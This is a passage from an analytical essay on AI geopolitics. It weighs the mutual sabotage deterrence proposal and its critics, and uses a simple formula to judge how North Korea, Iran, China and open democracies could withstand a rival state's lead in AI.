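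A regime might miss a rival's AI breakthrough and act too late, or wrongly believe that one is close and attack needlessly. Even a good spy agency would often make the second mistake. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough in one month out of 100, and the agency detects this 90% of the time but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real, so a regime that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that did not yet threaten it.

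Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They want states to discuss what would provoke sabotage and to let others inspect their data centres. They add that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

They are right that rivals would spy on and sabotage each other anyway. But inspection is a difficult remedy for an authoritarian regime, because to reassure its rival it would have to admit foreigners or their instruments to some of its most sensitive buildings. AI Frontiers also predicts that China will find it easier to spy on American laboratories than the United States will to spy on Chinese ones, so the leading state might be the more likely of the two to misjudge the other's progress.

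Other critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state that stops its own programme loses as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, so it might as well carry on. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate through superintelligence, since the two are probably only months apart.

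Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous, because a leading state that protects its laboratories from spies may give a frightened rival a reason to consider bombing them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and damage it. If AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

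Two later proposals from RAND rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever rivals build, so that finishing second would not be a disaster. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that rivals restrain themselves and reassure each other. A lagging regime can also become more resilient by repairing its software and keeping manual backups. This reduces d in the formula and, unlike sabotage, gives the rival little reason to attack.

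### Four kinds of state

North Korea has the e closest to zero. Foreign AI can neither persuade most of its people nor read their messages, so the gap hardly matters for controlling them. But the state isn't fully isolated. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and its IT workers earn foreign money by posing as remote employees elsewhere. These people and the connected elite are more exposed than anyone else, and the regime depends on them. If a foreign state's AI did loosen the Kims' hold, it would probably start with them.

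Iran had a high P and was highly exposed, and Israel showed it could do a lot with what it reached. On rough guesses for each quantity, the regime should have fallen. It may have held because the war reduced public pressure, because the disruption lasted only hours, or because its capacity was greater than outsiders thought. The formula is consistent with all three explanations, so we can't use it to tell which is right. With five unmeasured quantities, it can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards, so it is more useful for working out what matters than for predicting which regimes will fall.

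China has a connected economy and stores vast amounts of data about its citizens on servers, so a skilled intruder could reach many of the systems it uses for control. But its AI is only months behind, and it has a large security industry and can run capable models to look for flaws. So for now, d is probably small for China, and K is large. China could also reduce its exposure further, though it has more foreign trade to lose than Iran had. Of the three authoritarian states, it has the most to lose if the gap grows.

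An open democracy is more exposed than any of them. Foreigners can read its press, address its voters and recruit its citizens, sometimes cheaply. Israel has registered more than 60 cases of alleged spying for Iran since October 2023, according to Eyal. Yet a democracy can survive pressure that would topple a dictatorship, because voters can remove the government without bringing down the state. The constitutional order does have to hold, including courts that people obey and elections whose losers accept the result.

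A democracy whose AI lagged far behind an autocracy's would still have a serious problem. It couldn't isolate itself as much as North Korea does and remain a democracy. It would have to rely on secure software, public trust and perhaps AI from a stronger ally, which the ally could withdraw, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. It would be most vulnerable if a foreign state could persuade much of the public that an election had been stolen, because elections would then no longer relieve public discontent.

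### A lead of months and a lead that grows

Suppose a regime's AI is always six months behind a frontier that advances at a steady pace. The regime keeps repairing old flaws while the leading state finds new ones, so the regime is never fully secure, but d stays roughly constant. It can reduce its exposure below its limit once and then keep it there.

If the difference in capability keeps growing, the limit keeps falling. For a regime with K = 100 and P = 60, it might change like this:

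| d | s | Highest exposure the regime can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 13% |

The limit never reaches zero, because an outsider can disable only what it can reach. Even against the kind of AI Amodei imagines, a regime could in principle survive by withdrawing far enough. But the table holds K and P fixed, and each withdrawal would reduce the regime's margin and probably slow its AI research, which would widen the gap. A far more capable AI might also reach people and machines that had seemed isolated, for instance by recruiting the technicians who carry data in and out by hand.

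The lag in months doesn't show which situation a regime is in, because once progress at the frontier speeds up, the difference in capability grows even if the lag stays constant.

Which state has to act quickly also depends on whether the lead is short and steady or growing. With a short and steady lead, the leading state has to use each advantage before its rival catches up. If the lead is growing, the leading state can wait, but the lagging regime has to act soon because it has fewer ways to defend itself every month. That is when the regime has the strongest reasons to steal the leading state's models, sabotage the leading state's data centres or seek an agreement while it still has something to bargain with.
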